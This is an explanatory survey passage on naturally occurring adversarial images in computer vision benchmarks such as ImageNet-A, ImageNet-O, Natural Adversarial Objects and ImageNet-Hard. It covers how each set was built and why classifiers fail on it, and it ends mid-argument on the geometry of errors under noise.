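# Naturally occurring adversarial inputs in image benchmarks and deployed perception systems

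## What counts as a naturally occurring adversarial input?

A naturally occurring adversarial input is an ordinary, unaltered photograph or scene that a person understands easily but a computer vision model gets badly wrong. Most research on such inputs uses collections of photographs that researchers picked because models failed on them. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known collection, ImageNet-A, which holds 7,500 pictures from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist.

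One of these pictures shows an American alligator swimming. A person who knows the animal can name it at once, but ResNet-50, a widely used image recognition network, misclassifies it. Classifiers labeled other frames of the swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

The standard example of a crafted input starts from a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave it to a network called GoogLeNet, which answered "panda" with a score of 57.7%. They then replaced the image x with

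x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where y is the correct label, θ stands for the network's internal parameters, and J is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it makes the error grow. The formula moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction. Here ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, so the new picture looks identical to the old one. GoogLeNet answered "gibbon" with a score of 99.3%.

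A person easily recognizes both images, while the network gives answers that no person would give. The panda image is an altered version of a photograph that the network classified correctly, and someone had to compute the alteration from the network's own parameters. But the network misclassified the alligator photograph exactly as the camera took it.

### Basic terms of image recognition

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and gives each class on a fixed list a score between 0 and 1. Its answer is the class with the highest score, and that score is its confidence. The answer can be wrong even when confidence is high, as the gibbon example shows. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the answer matches the recorded label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the recorded label is among the five highest-scoring classes.

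Driving systems must locate objects as well as classify them, so an object detector outputs a set of boxes, each around one object in the camera image. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines a misperception as a camera frame together with an output that differs from the true one. Failing to detect an oncoming lorry is therefore a misperception, whereas detecting it correctly and turning in front of it anyway is a bad decision.

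Most research on image classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection that contained 14,197,122 labelled images in August 2014, sorted under 21,841 concepts (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The annual competition used a subset with 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, and researchers who say "ImageNet" usually mean this subset. It has 1,281,167 images for training a classifier and separate sets of 50,000 and 100,000 images for evaluating it.

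The winning top-5 error on this benchmark fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts, and the organisers then retired the classification contest. A human annotator who had practised on the classes had an error rate of 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first machine result below that figure, 4.94%, but cautioned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. The machines did better partly because they were good at fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds.

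Another reason for the warning is that ImageNet's test images come from the same kinds of source as its training images, so a high score shows how well a classifier handles similar images. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the shift in ImageNet-A with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections and is close to zero when they match. The distance was about 0.99 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets, and 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation set.

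Ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on usual photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, but a network called DenseNet-121 scored about 2% on ImageNet-A itself. Newer models do better, though unevenly. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models trained on images paired with text. The SigLIP2 family did best across nearly all the tests, while versions of CLIP with extra training against crafted noise reached only 34.17% on ImageNet-A, below standard CLIP.

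### The three conditions

Under the working definition, a naturally occurring adversarial input must be unmodified and easy for a person to interpret, and the model must get it badly wrong.

"Unmodified" has to apply to the scene in front of the camera as well as to the image file. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes how an attacker could put stickers or paint on a stop sign so that a self-driving car takes it for a different sign. The image file is unedited in that case, but the input is as crafted as the panda. The same article shows that crafted images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. In its example, a classifier labelled a smartphone photograph of a printed, crafted image of a washer as a "safe".

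Staged scenes without an attacker are harder to classify. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes ObjectNet as a test set covering 313 classes of objects in uncommon orientations, locations and viewpoints. Suppose a photographer lays a chair on its back for such a picture. The photographer didn't use any model's errors to choose the pose, and chairs do fall over, so a failure on the picture reveals a real weakness. The picture can therefore count as a natural adversarial input. But the photographer decided how many chairs would lie on their backs, so the share of such pictures in the test set doesn't show how often a camera in ordinary use would encounter one.

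The condition about the human reader excludes images on which a model's answer is merely debatable. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, had five reviewers go through the remaining errors of a large ImageNet classifier. One image showed an unbaked bagel. Its recorded label was "dough", but the model's answer, "bagel", was also reasonable.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) applies the condition strictly. It proposes a contest in which attackers try to make a model confuse birds with bicycles, and an image enters the dataset only if several people all agree that it obviously shows one or the other. Few classes are as easy to recognize as these two. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) notes that typical people may not be able to identify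 an ImageNet class such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", and it merges some of the fine classes into six familiar ones, including dog, cat and broccoli.

Their experiment also shows that "easily" must assume enough time to look. They showed 38 people images for about a fifteenth of a second each, and noise they had designed to mislead networks also swayed the viewers' answers. A fair comparison is with a person who knows the class and has that time. Even then, ImageNet-A meets the condition only approximately. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students were about 90% accurate on it. The remaining answers differed from the recorded label, either because the image was hard or because the label was wrong.

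Requiring the model to be *badly* wrong excludes near misses. Norwich terriers and Norfolk terriers look much alike, and a classifier that confuses them makes an error most people would make too. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is a much worse error. Hendrycks and colleagues use this contrast to explain why they chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They wanted any confusion among those 200 to be egregious.

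Vasudevan and colleagues made a similar distinction. They call a mistake major if a person who understands the class definitions would find it obviously incorrect, as when the model labelled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. An example of a minor mistake is labelling a kuvasz as a Great Pyrenees, another breed of dog. Of their main model's errors that remained after review, 59.3% were minor, so a count that ignored severity would consist largely of such fine distinctions. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that the classification depends partly on the reviewers' own view of the world. In driving, severity also depends on position. Salay and colleagues note that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous if it is close but harmless if it is far away.

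An input can be naturally adversarial even if the model has little confidence in its wrong answer. For ImageNet-A, the models used in the selection had to give the correct class a low score, but they could spread the rest over several wrong classes. By contrast, the contest proposed by Brown and colleagues penalises only confident mistakes, and a model may abstain when it is unsure.

### The dispute over the word "adversarial"

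Researchers disagree about whether an unaltered photograph can be adversarial. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used the term for images that someone had altered with small, deliberately worst-case changes. They compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on naturally occurring data but collapses on inputs that are improbable in that data. By that account, an adversarial photograph straight from the camera is almost a contradiction in terms, but ImageNet-A was evidence that classifiers also fail on some natural images.

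Most later authors cite a broader definition from the 2017 article, in which Goodfellow and five co-authors apply the term to any input that an attacker deliberately made so that a model would get it wrong. This definition requires an attacker but doesn't limit the size of the change.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observed that the literature had no consistent definition and adopted this one. They concluded from it that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, and that the input itself need not be special. In some of the situations they consider, the attacker may submit anything that meets a loose requirement, such as any picture of a cat. The attacker could then look for an unaltered cat photograph on which the model fails. Brown and colleagues list this kind of guess-and-check among the known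 attacks on image classifiers.

Hendrycks and colleagues quote the 2017 definition and extend it to ImageNet-A by adding that real-world images "may be chosen adversarially". An image therefore counts if someone selects it to cause a mistake, regardless of why it was photographed.

This usage has never fully settled, even among the people who introduced it. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a dissertation by one of the creators of ImageNet-A, defines adversarial examples as modifications to inputs, yet calls the unmodified ImageNet-A pictures "hard-negative examples or natural adversarial examples". More recent work differs on how broadly to apply the term. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images, formally defines an adversarial image as one that someone derived from an original image, which excludes ImageNet-A. Jia and colleagues use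 the term more broadly. Their "natural adversarial" tests include photographs of objects with misleading labels stuck on them, and artificial pictures that an image generator made from prompts optimised to fool a classifier. Under the working definition, both are crafted, since someone designed them to cause errors.

The best reason for keeping the word "adversarial" is that selecting images a model gets wrong is also a search for failures. In the panda case, the search runs through tiny changes to a single image. ImageNet-A was built by searching a large pool of existing photographs and keeping those that ResNet-50 models got wrong, a procedure known as filtering. The photographs are unaltered, but they were still chosen because a model fails on them, so accuracy on them measures performance in bad cases.

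A crafted attack can turn almost any image into a failure. With a larger ε of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a simple handwritten-digit classifier's error rate to 99.9%. The number of crafted examples therefore depends on how many people choose to make. Filtering can find only failures that cameras have already recorded, so its yield depends on how many the pool contains. Natural adversarial inputs thus have a base rate, meaning their share of a stated population of images or scenes before anyone selects among them.

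A score on ImageNet-A does not measure that rate. DenseNet-121 got about 98% of the collection wrong, compared with about 10% or less of the usual photographs of the same classes, but the gap reflects how the pictures were selected as well as the network. DenseNet-121 was not used to choose the pictures, so its failures cannot be attributed to filtering against that network. They still do not show how many such pictures a camera would capture in a day, or how many of the recorded failures are real errors. This leaves open how common natural adversarial inputs are among the images and road scenes that models process in ordinary use, and whether filtering makes them look more common than they are, by collecting wrong labels along with real errors and by favouring the weaknesses of the model used to filter.

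## How were the best-known test sets built?

The best-known test sets of natural adversarial inputs are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, which Hendrycks and colleagues built together, and the later Natural Adversarial Objects and ImageNet-Hard. Researchers built all four by filtering a large pool of existing images and checking the rest by hand. Each selection rule favoured some kinds of failure over others, so a score on one of these sets means little unless the reader knows its rules.

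### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the classes before they looked for pictures. They dropped lookalikes such as the two terriers, rare classes such as "snow leopard", coarse ones such as "spiral", and things whose appearance had changed much since 2012, such as "iPod". They also left out "valley", because valleys are often the background in pictures of something else, and avoided classes that tend to overlap, such as "bee", "bee house" and "honeycomb". A wrong answer among the remaining 200 classes is hard to excuse as a fine distinction or as the correct name of another object in the picture.

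The short list of classes also limits which mistakes are possible, since the filter models could answer only with one of the 200. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect by applying most of the ImageNet-A rules to ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes, with a single ResNet-50 as the filter model. Restricting the network to 200 possible answers instead of 1,000 cut the number of pictures the filter kept by about two thirds, because most of the network's errors had been confusions with one of the 800 excluded classes.

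Hendrycks and colleagues collected pictures from iNaturalist, where users upload and label photographs of animals, from Flickr, where users tag photographs of objects, and from the search engine DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's own test set was too small because the first round of filtering would have left some classes with no pictures. The new sources made the pool much larger, but as a result ImageNet-A differs from ImageNet in where its pictures come from as well as in how hard they are. The labels at this stage were the ones users had supplied.

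The researchers then filtered the images with two versions of ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained one further on the 200 chosen classes and ignored the other's scores for the remaining 800. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes. An image stayed in the pool only if both networks failed on it. This removes some images that one network gets wrong because of a quirk in its training run, but it can't remove those that both get wrong because of weaknesses arising from their shared design and training data.

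Hendrycks and colleagues tested both networks on ten crops of each photograph and discarded the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly. Normally, software shrinks a photograph until its shorter side measures 256 pixels, and the classifier receives only a square of 224 by 224 pixels cut from the middle. Ten-crop evaluation uses five such squares, usually the four corners and the centre, and a mirror image of each. The ten-crop rule removes photographs that a model fails on only because the standard crop cut off the object.

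The rule helps much less with objects that are small in the frame, because they stay small in all ten crops. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageNet-Hard* that just enlarging each ImageNet-A picture and cropping its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from below 1% to 14.58%. ImageNet-A pictures also contain more objects on average than ImageNet pictures do. In Guo's replay, the labelled object covered a median of 21% of the picture among correctly labelled pictures that survived the filter, compared with 44% across all pictures of the same classes. So the filter favours small objects, often in cluttered surroundings, and some apparent failures to recognize an unusual animal are failures to find it in the picture.

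Hendrycks and colleagues next removed any misclassified picture if either network gave the correct class a score above 15%. This excluded near misses, in which the correct class came a close second. In Guo's replay, this rule removed about a third of the pictures that had survived the ten crops.

Certain mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, dominated the remaining pictures. A second round of filtering therefore limited the shortlist to at most 15 pictures per type of confusion. This makes ImageNet-A more varied, but its mix of errors no longer reflects how often networks make each one.

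In the last step, graduate students memorized the classes and spent several months selecting images that were clear, correctly labelled and free of objects from other classes. They stopped at 7,500 because of limited time; hundreds more dragonfly pictures alone would have qualified. Because the images were selected by hand, the collection is not a random sample even of the filter models' failures, and it leans towards the mistakes that look most glaring to people.

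Language researchers had used similar filtering before, but mostly to remove the easiest examples from a dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest and dropped everything of intermediate difficulty. The filtering was so severe that a ResNet-50 they trained from scratch, which had played no part in it, scored only 2.17% at release, almost the same as DenseNet-121's 2.16%. People score about 90% on these pictures, and classifiers score about the same on ordinary ones. When Taesiri and colleagues tested a widely distributed ResNet-50, it scored 0.21%, below the 0.5% expected from guessing at random among 200 classes. A network is unlikely to score below chance unless someone chose the pictures to defeat it or a similar network.

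Changes to training helped little. Training against crafted noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 1.68%. The best data augmentation method, CutMix, which pastes regions of one training picture into another, raised it to 7.3%. Pre-training on about 14 million pictures in some 21,000 classes raised it to 11.41%. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained the network further on four fifths of ImageNet-A, it scored below 2% on the remaining fifth. This suggests that the pictures don't share a simple feature that a network could learn from a few thousand examples. Newer network designs did better. The largest version of DeiT, a network built without convolutions, scored 28.2%. In 2025, *Perception Encoder* reported an accuracy of 92.6%.

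### ImageNet-O

The companion set, ImageNet-O, instead tests whether a classifier's confidence is low when a picture shows something outside its list of classes. An ImageNet classifier assigns every picture to a class on its list, even when none fits. Ideally its confidence is then low, which warns the user that the label may be wrong. ImageNet-O consists of pictures that fit none of the classes but still receive a label with high confidence.

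Hendrycks and colleagues started with the larger ImageNet collection of roughly 22,000 classes and removed the 1,000 that classifiers normally learn. From the remaining pictures, they kept those to which a ResNet-50 assigned one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. One shows a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which is not among the 1,000 classes, although triceratops is.

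Earlier tests used scenes, close-ups of textures or computer-generated blobs as the unfamiliar images. A program could spot some of these from simple image statistics, without recognizing what they showed. The pictures in ImageNet-O were collected the same way as ImageNet's own, so they differ from familiar ones mainly in what they show. This shared origin also makes the test trivial for a model trained on the larger collection.

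Accuracy makes no sense here because no answer on the list is correct. The test instead mixes the 2,000 unknown pictures with ImageNet's validation pictures of 200 familiar classes and checks whether low confidence separates the two groups. Each picture x receives the anomaly score

s(x) = −maxₖ pₖ(x)

where pₖ(x) is the classifier's score for class k. The less confident the classifier, the higher the anomaly score. An evaluator picks a threshold and flags every picture above it as unknown. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are unknown, and recall is the share of the 2,000 unknown pictures that the threshold catches. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lets in more familiar pictures. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUPR) is the result. A perfect detector reaches 100%.

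The chance level follows from the mix. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so the 200 familiar classes contribute 10,000. If the anomaly scores were random, the flagged pictures would contain the same proportion of unknown ones at any threshold, namely 2,000 / 12,000, or 16.67%. At release several networks scored slightly below that:

| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-O AUPR (%) |
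|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77 | 15.44 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16 | 16.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.17 | 16.20 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05 | 18.00 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2 | 20.51 |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4 | 23.90 |
| DeiT-base | 28.2 | 24.8 |

For the first three networks, low confidence was no better than chance at detecting unknown objects. Hendrycks and colleagues had selected the pictures for high confidence in a similar network, so this result doesn't show that the networks' confidence is useless in general. The better designs helped much less on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-A. Three other methods of detecting unknown objects didn't help substantially either.

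### Natural Adversarial Objects

Object detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers. They may mislabel an object, draw a box where there is no object, or miss an object entirely. Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) adapted the filtering method to detectors in *Natural Adversarial Objects*. Their filter model was EfficientDet-D7, trained on COCO, the standard detection benchmark, which has 80 categories of everyday objects. They ran it on the training images of OpenImages, a collection of about 1.9 million pictures with boxes for 600 kinds of object.

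Researchers compare a detector's box with a recorded one by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Lau and colleagues treated a value above 0.5 as a match. They then looked for errors made with a confidence above 0.8, in which the detector's box either matched a recorded box but had the wrong label or matched no recorded box. They ignored missed objects, which they found to be common, especially in crowded scenes. The test set would therefore exclude an oncoming lorry that a driving system fails to detect, although this is one of the most dangerous misperceptions.

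Many of the apparent errors were not the detector's fault, because the OpenImages annotations are incomplete. If the annotators of a picture marked a horse but not the sheep beside it, a detector that correctly finds the sheep appears to be wrong. Lau and colleagues therefore had people check whether the object really belonged to its recorded class, or to the class that the detector had given it. The annotators also answered four questions about how easy the object was to classify:

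- Does the box fit the object, without being too big or too small?
- Is the object blurry?
- Does something in front hide part of it?
- Is it only a depiction, such as a drawing or a picture on a billboard?

Five people judged each candidate image, and fewer than a fifth passed by majority vote. These checks exclude blur, partial views and billboards, so the remaining failures are hard to blame on a poor view, although car cameras constantly record all three. A second group of annotators then drew boxes around every object in the images from the 80 COCO categories, and reviewers corrected their work. The finished set has 7,934 images with 9,943 such objects.

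The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). For each category, an evaluator ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and computes the area under a precision-recall curve, much as for ImageNet-O, and then averages over the categories. Lau and colleagues tested seven detectors:

| Detector | COCO validation (mAP) | Natural Adversarial Objects (mAP) | Same, ignoring objects outside the 80 categories |
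|---|---|---|---|
| Faster RCNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| RetinaNet-R50 | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 (on COCO's test-dev set) | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| Mask RCNN R50 | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

Lau and colleagues report that EfficientDet-D7's score drops by 74.5%. This is a relative fall, from 53.4 to 13.6, or 39.8 points. Relative falls are a poor way to rank detectors because they depend on the starting score. Faster RCNN's score fell by only 36.3%, but it ended up nearly the same as EfficientDet-D7's because it started much lower.

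Part of the drop comes from objects outside the detector's categories. COCO has no category for sharks, so when EfficientDet-D7 labels a shark "airplane", the only correct output would have been no box. ImageNet-O tests for the same failure. Seven of the eight typical confusions that Lau and colleagues illustrate are of this type, including a coin mistaken for a clock and a moth mistaken for an umbrella. The eighth is a car mistaken for a motorcycle.

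The scores in the last column of the table don't count boxes on objects outside the 80 categories as errors. EfficientDet-D7 then scores 26.6, so unknown objects account for about a third of the original fall. This corrected score is a better measure of how the detector handles objects it has learned, and it is still only half of the 53.4 on COCO. The same correction removes the fall altogether for Faster RCNN, which scores 21.2 on COCO and 22.8 here. For each of the other six detectors, more than half of the fall remains.

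The images contain on average 1.3 objects from the COCO categories, compared with 7.4 in COCO's validation images. A detector therefore has few objects it can correctly detect, and the filtering makes it likely to draw wrong boxes.

### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues suspected that much of the difficulty in existing test sets came from how the images were framed. If a model can identify an object when the image is zoomed in, then it failed on the full picture because it didn't find the object. They set out to collect images that a strong model misclassifies no matter how they are framed.

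The zooming procedure resizes each image so that its shorter side has one of 36 lengths, from 10 to 1,024 pixels. It then divides the image into a three-by-three grid and takes a 224-by-224-pixel crop centred on each cell, filling in black where the image is too small. This gives 36 × 9 = 324 versions of each image. The filter model was OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, which was trained on images paired with text and classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the classes. An image was kept only if CLIP misclassified all 324 versions.

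This rule is much stricter than ImageNet-A's ten-crop rule, and it selects different images. Guo also reapplied this rule and found that it keeps almost no images with small objects. It also discards some images that a model classifies correctly only by luck. Taesiri and colleagues put the success rate of random guessing at 32.4%, given 324 attempts at 1,000 classes.

The candidate images for ImageNet-Hard came from seven existing test sets, including ImageNet itself, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and a collection of black-and-white sketches. Another of the seven, ImageNet-C, consists of artificially damaged ImageNet photographs, and Taesiri and colleagues used six kinds of damage, including fog, snow and impulse noise. Guo traced 1,095 images in the finished set, about a tenth of the total, to these copies. They are not natural adversarial inputs under the working definition, because a program altered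 them. ImageNet-Hard is therefore a broader collection of difficult images than its predecessors.

Taesiri and colleagues then cleaned the 13,925 images that remained after zooming. They first removed 295 that were obviously unusable, including an entirely black picture labelled "great white shark". The first author then flagged 3,133 images with doubtful labels. Three students examined all of these, and 38 others examined 50 each. A flagged image stayed if all three students accepted its label, or if two did and everyone in the second group who had seen it agreed. This removed 2,280 images. Finally, the team removed 370 images from pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart even in principle, such as "tub" and "bathtub", which left 10,980.

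At release, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 1.86% on the set, and none of 68 models from OpenCLIP, an open-source family built on the same approach, reached 16%. ResNet-50 scored 14.74%. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 7.34%, although CLIP was far better than AlexNet on nearly all the source collections. This reversal is a result of using CLIP as the filter model and doesn't show which network is better at recognizing images. The best score was 39.00%, from EfficientNet-L2, which uses larger images (800 by 800 pixels) and scores 88.40% on ImageNet.

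Unlike ImageNet-A, the set Taesiri and colleagues built keeps nearly all of the 1,000 classes, so some of the errors are mild. They gave a language model the correct and incorrect names for each of EfficientNet-L2's mistakes and asked how closely the two were related. It classed 39.4% of the mistakes as mild, such as calling a bucket a barrel, and 60.6% as confusing unrelated things, such as calling a cloak a jigsaw puzzle. The language model was given only the names, so it could not check whether a picture showed a cloak. The set remains difficult in 2026, when the best of the 103 public classifiers Guo tested scored 42.2%, though Guo also estimates that about 36% of the images are mislabeled.

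## Why do ordinary images fool models, and is it the weakness that crafted attacks exploit?

Networks learn whatever predicts the label in their training images, including textures, backgrounds and parts of objects that a person would not rely on. Ordinary images fool them when those patterns point to the wrong answer. Crafted attacks also exploit predictive patterns, but mostly ones that are much fainter. Training networks to resist these attacks has done little to reduce most of their failures on ordinary images, and has made some worse.

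While building ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate pictures and described the mistakes that networks kept making. These descriptions can suggest causes but can't confirm them, because a picture that fools a network usually differs from an easy one in several ways. In later experiments, researchers tried to change one thing at a time.

### Texture, colour and shape

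Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that networks rely too heavily on colour and texture. In one example, a network confidently labelled a picture "banana" but classified it correctly after they changed the colours.

Lau and colleagues scrambled objects in images to test how much object detectors rely on texture. They swapped randomly chosen patches three times inside each box that EfficientDet-D7 had drawn, leaving the object barely recognizable by its shape. They then ran the detector again, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. In most categories, the detector's confidence changed only modestly. It mistook one shark for an airplane both before and after the shuffling.

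The detector can therefore classify an object without using its overall shape. But this was true for both ordinary COCO pictures and Natural Adversarial Objects, so reliance on texture doesn't by itself distinguish the failures from the successes. For example, stripes usually indicate a zebra, but they can also lead the detector to mistake a tiger for one, a confusion that Lau and colleagues illustrate.

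Texture is probably not the main problem. Networks can be trained to ignore it by repainting the training pictures with textures taken from works of art. This makes them much more robust to artificial damage such as noise and blur, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points.

Networks also seem to overgeneralize from shapes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that they mistook tricycles for bicycles, digital clocks for keyboards or calculators, and thin radiating lines for a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. Lau and colleagues examined a ceiling fan that a detector had labelled "airplane", using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to the output. The method attributed the label mostly to the blades and little to the lights in the middle of the fan.

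This evidence is weaker than the shuffling experiment because it consists of selected examples. That experiment found that overall shape hardly mattered, which is compatible with this evidence if the network responds to parts, such as a fin or a wheel, that can survive the shuffling.

Gaps in the training data make such errors more likely. COCO has no "fish" category, so it contains few underwater photographs, and a detector trained on it has few examples from which to learn how fish differ from birds. Lau and colleagues used a network to turn each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers and then plotted the pictures on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. Some regions with few COCO pictures had many from Natural Adversarial Objects, including clusters of fish that the detector labelled as birds, insects it labelled as umbrellas and vans it labelled as trucks.

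### Background and object size

A classifier learns from labels attached to whole pictures, so its training doesn't separate an object from its usual surroundings. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associated feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, wood with nails and dumpsters with garbage trucks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, measured how much of ImageNet-A's difficulty comes from the background. They began with saliency maps, which highlight the regions of a picture that contributed most to a network's answer. The network ResNeXt-50 classified only 6 of 100 randomly chosen pictures correctly. In about 70% of the misclassified pictures, the highlighted region did not overlap the object. The network classified one stingray as a "volcano" with a confidence of 0.878, largely because of its surroundings.

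Ten volunteers then cropped nearly every ImageNet-A picture to a rectangle around the object. Li and colleagues ran the same networks on the crops without retraining them:

| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | Same pictures, cropped to the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 25.17 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.81 | 29.42 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85 | 34.80 |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.17 | 38.03 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | 49.29 |
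| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73 | 59.63 |

The figure for ResNet-50 overstates the effect. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that ResNet-50 models got wrong, so ResNet-50's accuracy started at zero and any change to the pictures could only raise it. The filtering did not use the other networks, which still gained between 11 and 29 points.

Cropping also enlarges the object, because software scales each input to a fixed size. To separate this effect from that of removing the background, Li and colleagues grouped the crops by size and gave them to ResNet-50 at roughly the size the object had in the full picture. Accuracy was then 16.94%, so about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object. Enlarging the object further helped most with small objects, though not the very smallest. Doubling the size raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%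 for 868 objects whose longer side measured about 14 to 28 pixels, but only from 0.85% to 6.78% for 118 even smaller objects.

Higher resolution helps much less if the background is left in. Li and colleagues also adapted ResNet-50 to inputs of 800 by 600 pixels and tested it on the uncropped pictures, where it scored 3.91%.

The zoom study behind ImageNet-Hard also found that framing affects classification. Taesiri and colleagues counted an image as solvable if a network classified at least one zoomed version correctly. With the 36 most useful zooms, ResNet-50 solved 55.68% of ImageNet-A, compared with 18% for random guessing. With all 324 zooms it solved 66.68%, but that figure means little because 324 random guesses among 200 classes would usually include the right one. Both figures are upper limits, since picking the successful zoom requires knowing the answer.

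The study gives little support to the idea that networks fail because objects are off-centre. On ImageNet-A, zooming in on the middle of the picture worked far better than zooming in elsewhere, with a gap of about 25 points between the best and worst positions, compared with 1 to 5 points on most of the other test sets. The objects in ImageNet-A are therefore mostly near the middle but small. Taesiri and colleagues warn that a network could improve on this test set by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting better at recognizing unusual objects.

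Framing explains only some of the errors. Li and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-A-Plus, from 3,286 pictures in which ResNet-50 still misclassified the object after cropping. They reframed each picture so that the object filled about as much of it as in ordinary ImageNet pictures of its class. EfficientNet-B7 scored 36.33% on the reframed pictures and 28.61% on the originals. Two people trained on the classes by the researchers scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. Only those two were tested, after two other candidates failed the qualifying test, but the gap between people and the network is large. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the objects themselves, which may be partly hidden or seen from an unusual angle.

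Experiments on detectors appear to contradict those on classifiers. Lau and colleagues cut out the object a detector had identified with the most confidence and pasted it onto six new backgrounds, including a forest, a road and an underwater scene. The detector's confidence barely changed. In a separate test on 1,000 pictures, integrated gradients attributed detections mostly to pixels inside the bounding box for most categories. Lau and colleagues conclude that detectors make too little use of the background. Using the water around a shark, for example, could make a detector less likely to label the shark an airplane.

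The conflict probably arises because detectors, unlike classifiers, learn from boxes that mark where each object is. This fits Li and colleagues' results, in which a detector built on ResNeXt-101 scored 22.31% on ImageNet-A, while the classifier alone scored 7.43% with inputs of the same size. So background misleads classifiers that rely on it, but a model that ignores it loses information that could have exposed an error. CLIP, the model trained on images paired with text, also benefits from background. Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming in on the centre improved all the networks trained on ImageNet but not CLIP, which has trouble identifying an object in a tight crop.

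Newer models still differ in how well they find the object. In 2026 tests by Jia and colleagues, CLIP's saliency maps were diffuse on cluttered ImageNet-A pictures, while those of SigLIP2, the most accurate family, stayed closer to the main object. The researchers also switched off individual attention heads, the network components that combine information from different parts of an image. Certain heads responded strongly to misleading text in pictures, but the researchers found no such consistent pattern for ImageNet-A, which suggests that no single faulty component causes models' errors on it.

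### The argument for a shared cause

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) give a geometric argument that crafted examples follow from a much more ordinary weakness, which is that networks make some mistakes on randomly noisy pictures.

A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, has 3,072 values. Adding random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 to every value moves the picture a total distance of about σ√3072, or 5.54. But the noise spreads this movement over 3,072 dimensions, so the picture typically moves only about 0.1 in any one direction.

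Suppose that a flat boundary separates the points that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. Only movement straight towards the boundary can then cause an error. If 1% of the noisy copies cross it, it must be 2.33 standard deviations away, since a normally distributed quantity exceeds that value 1% of the time. The distance d from the original picture to the nearest error is therefore

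d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the error rate in noise and Φ⁻¹ converts that rate into a number of standard deviations. Here d is about 0.23. Random noise has to move the picture 5.54 to cause an occasional error, but an attacker who knows the right direction needs less than a twentieth of that distance.

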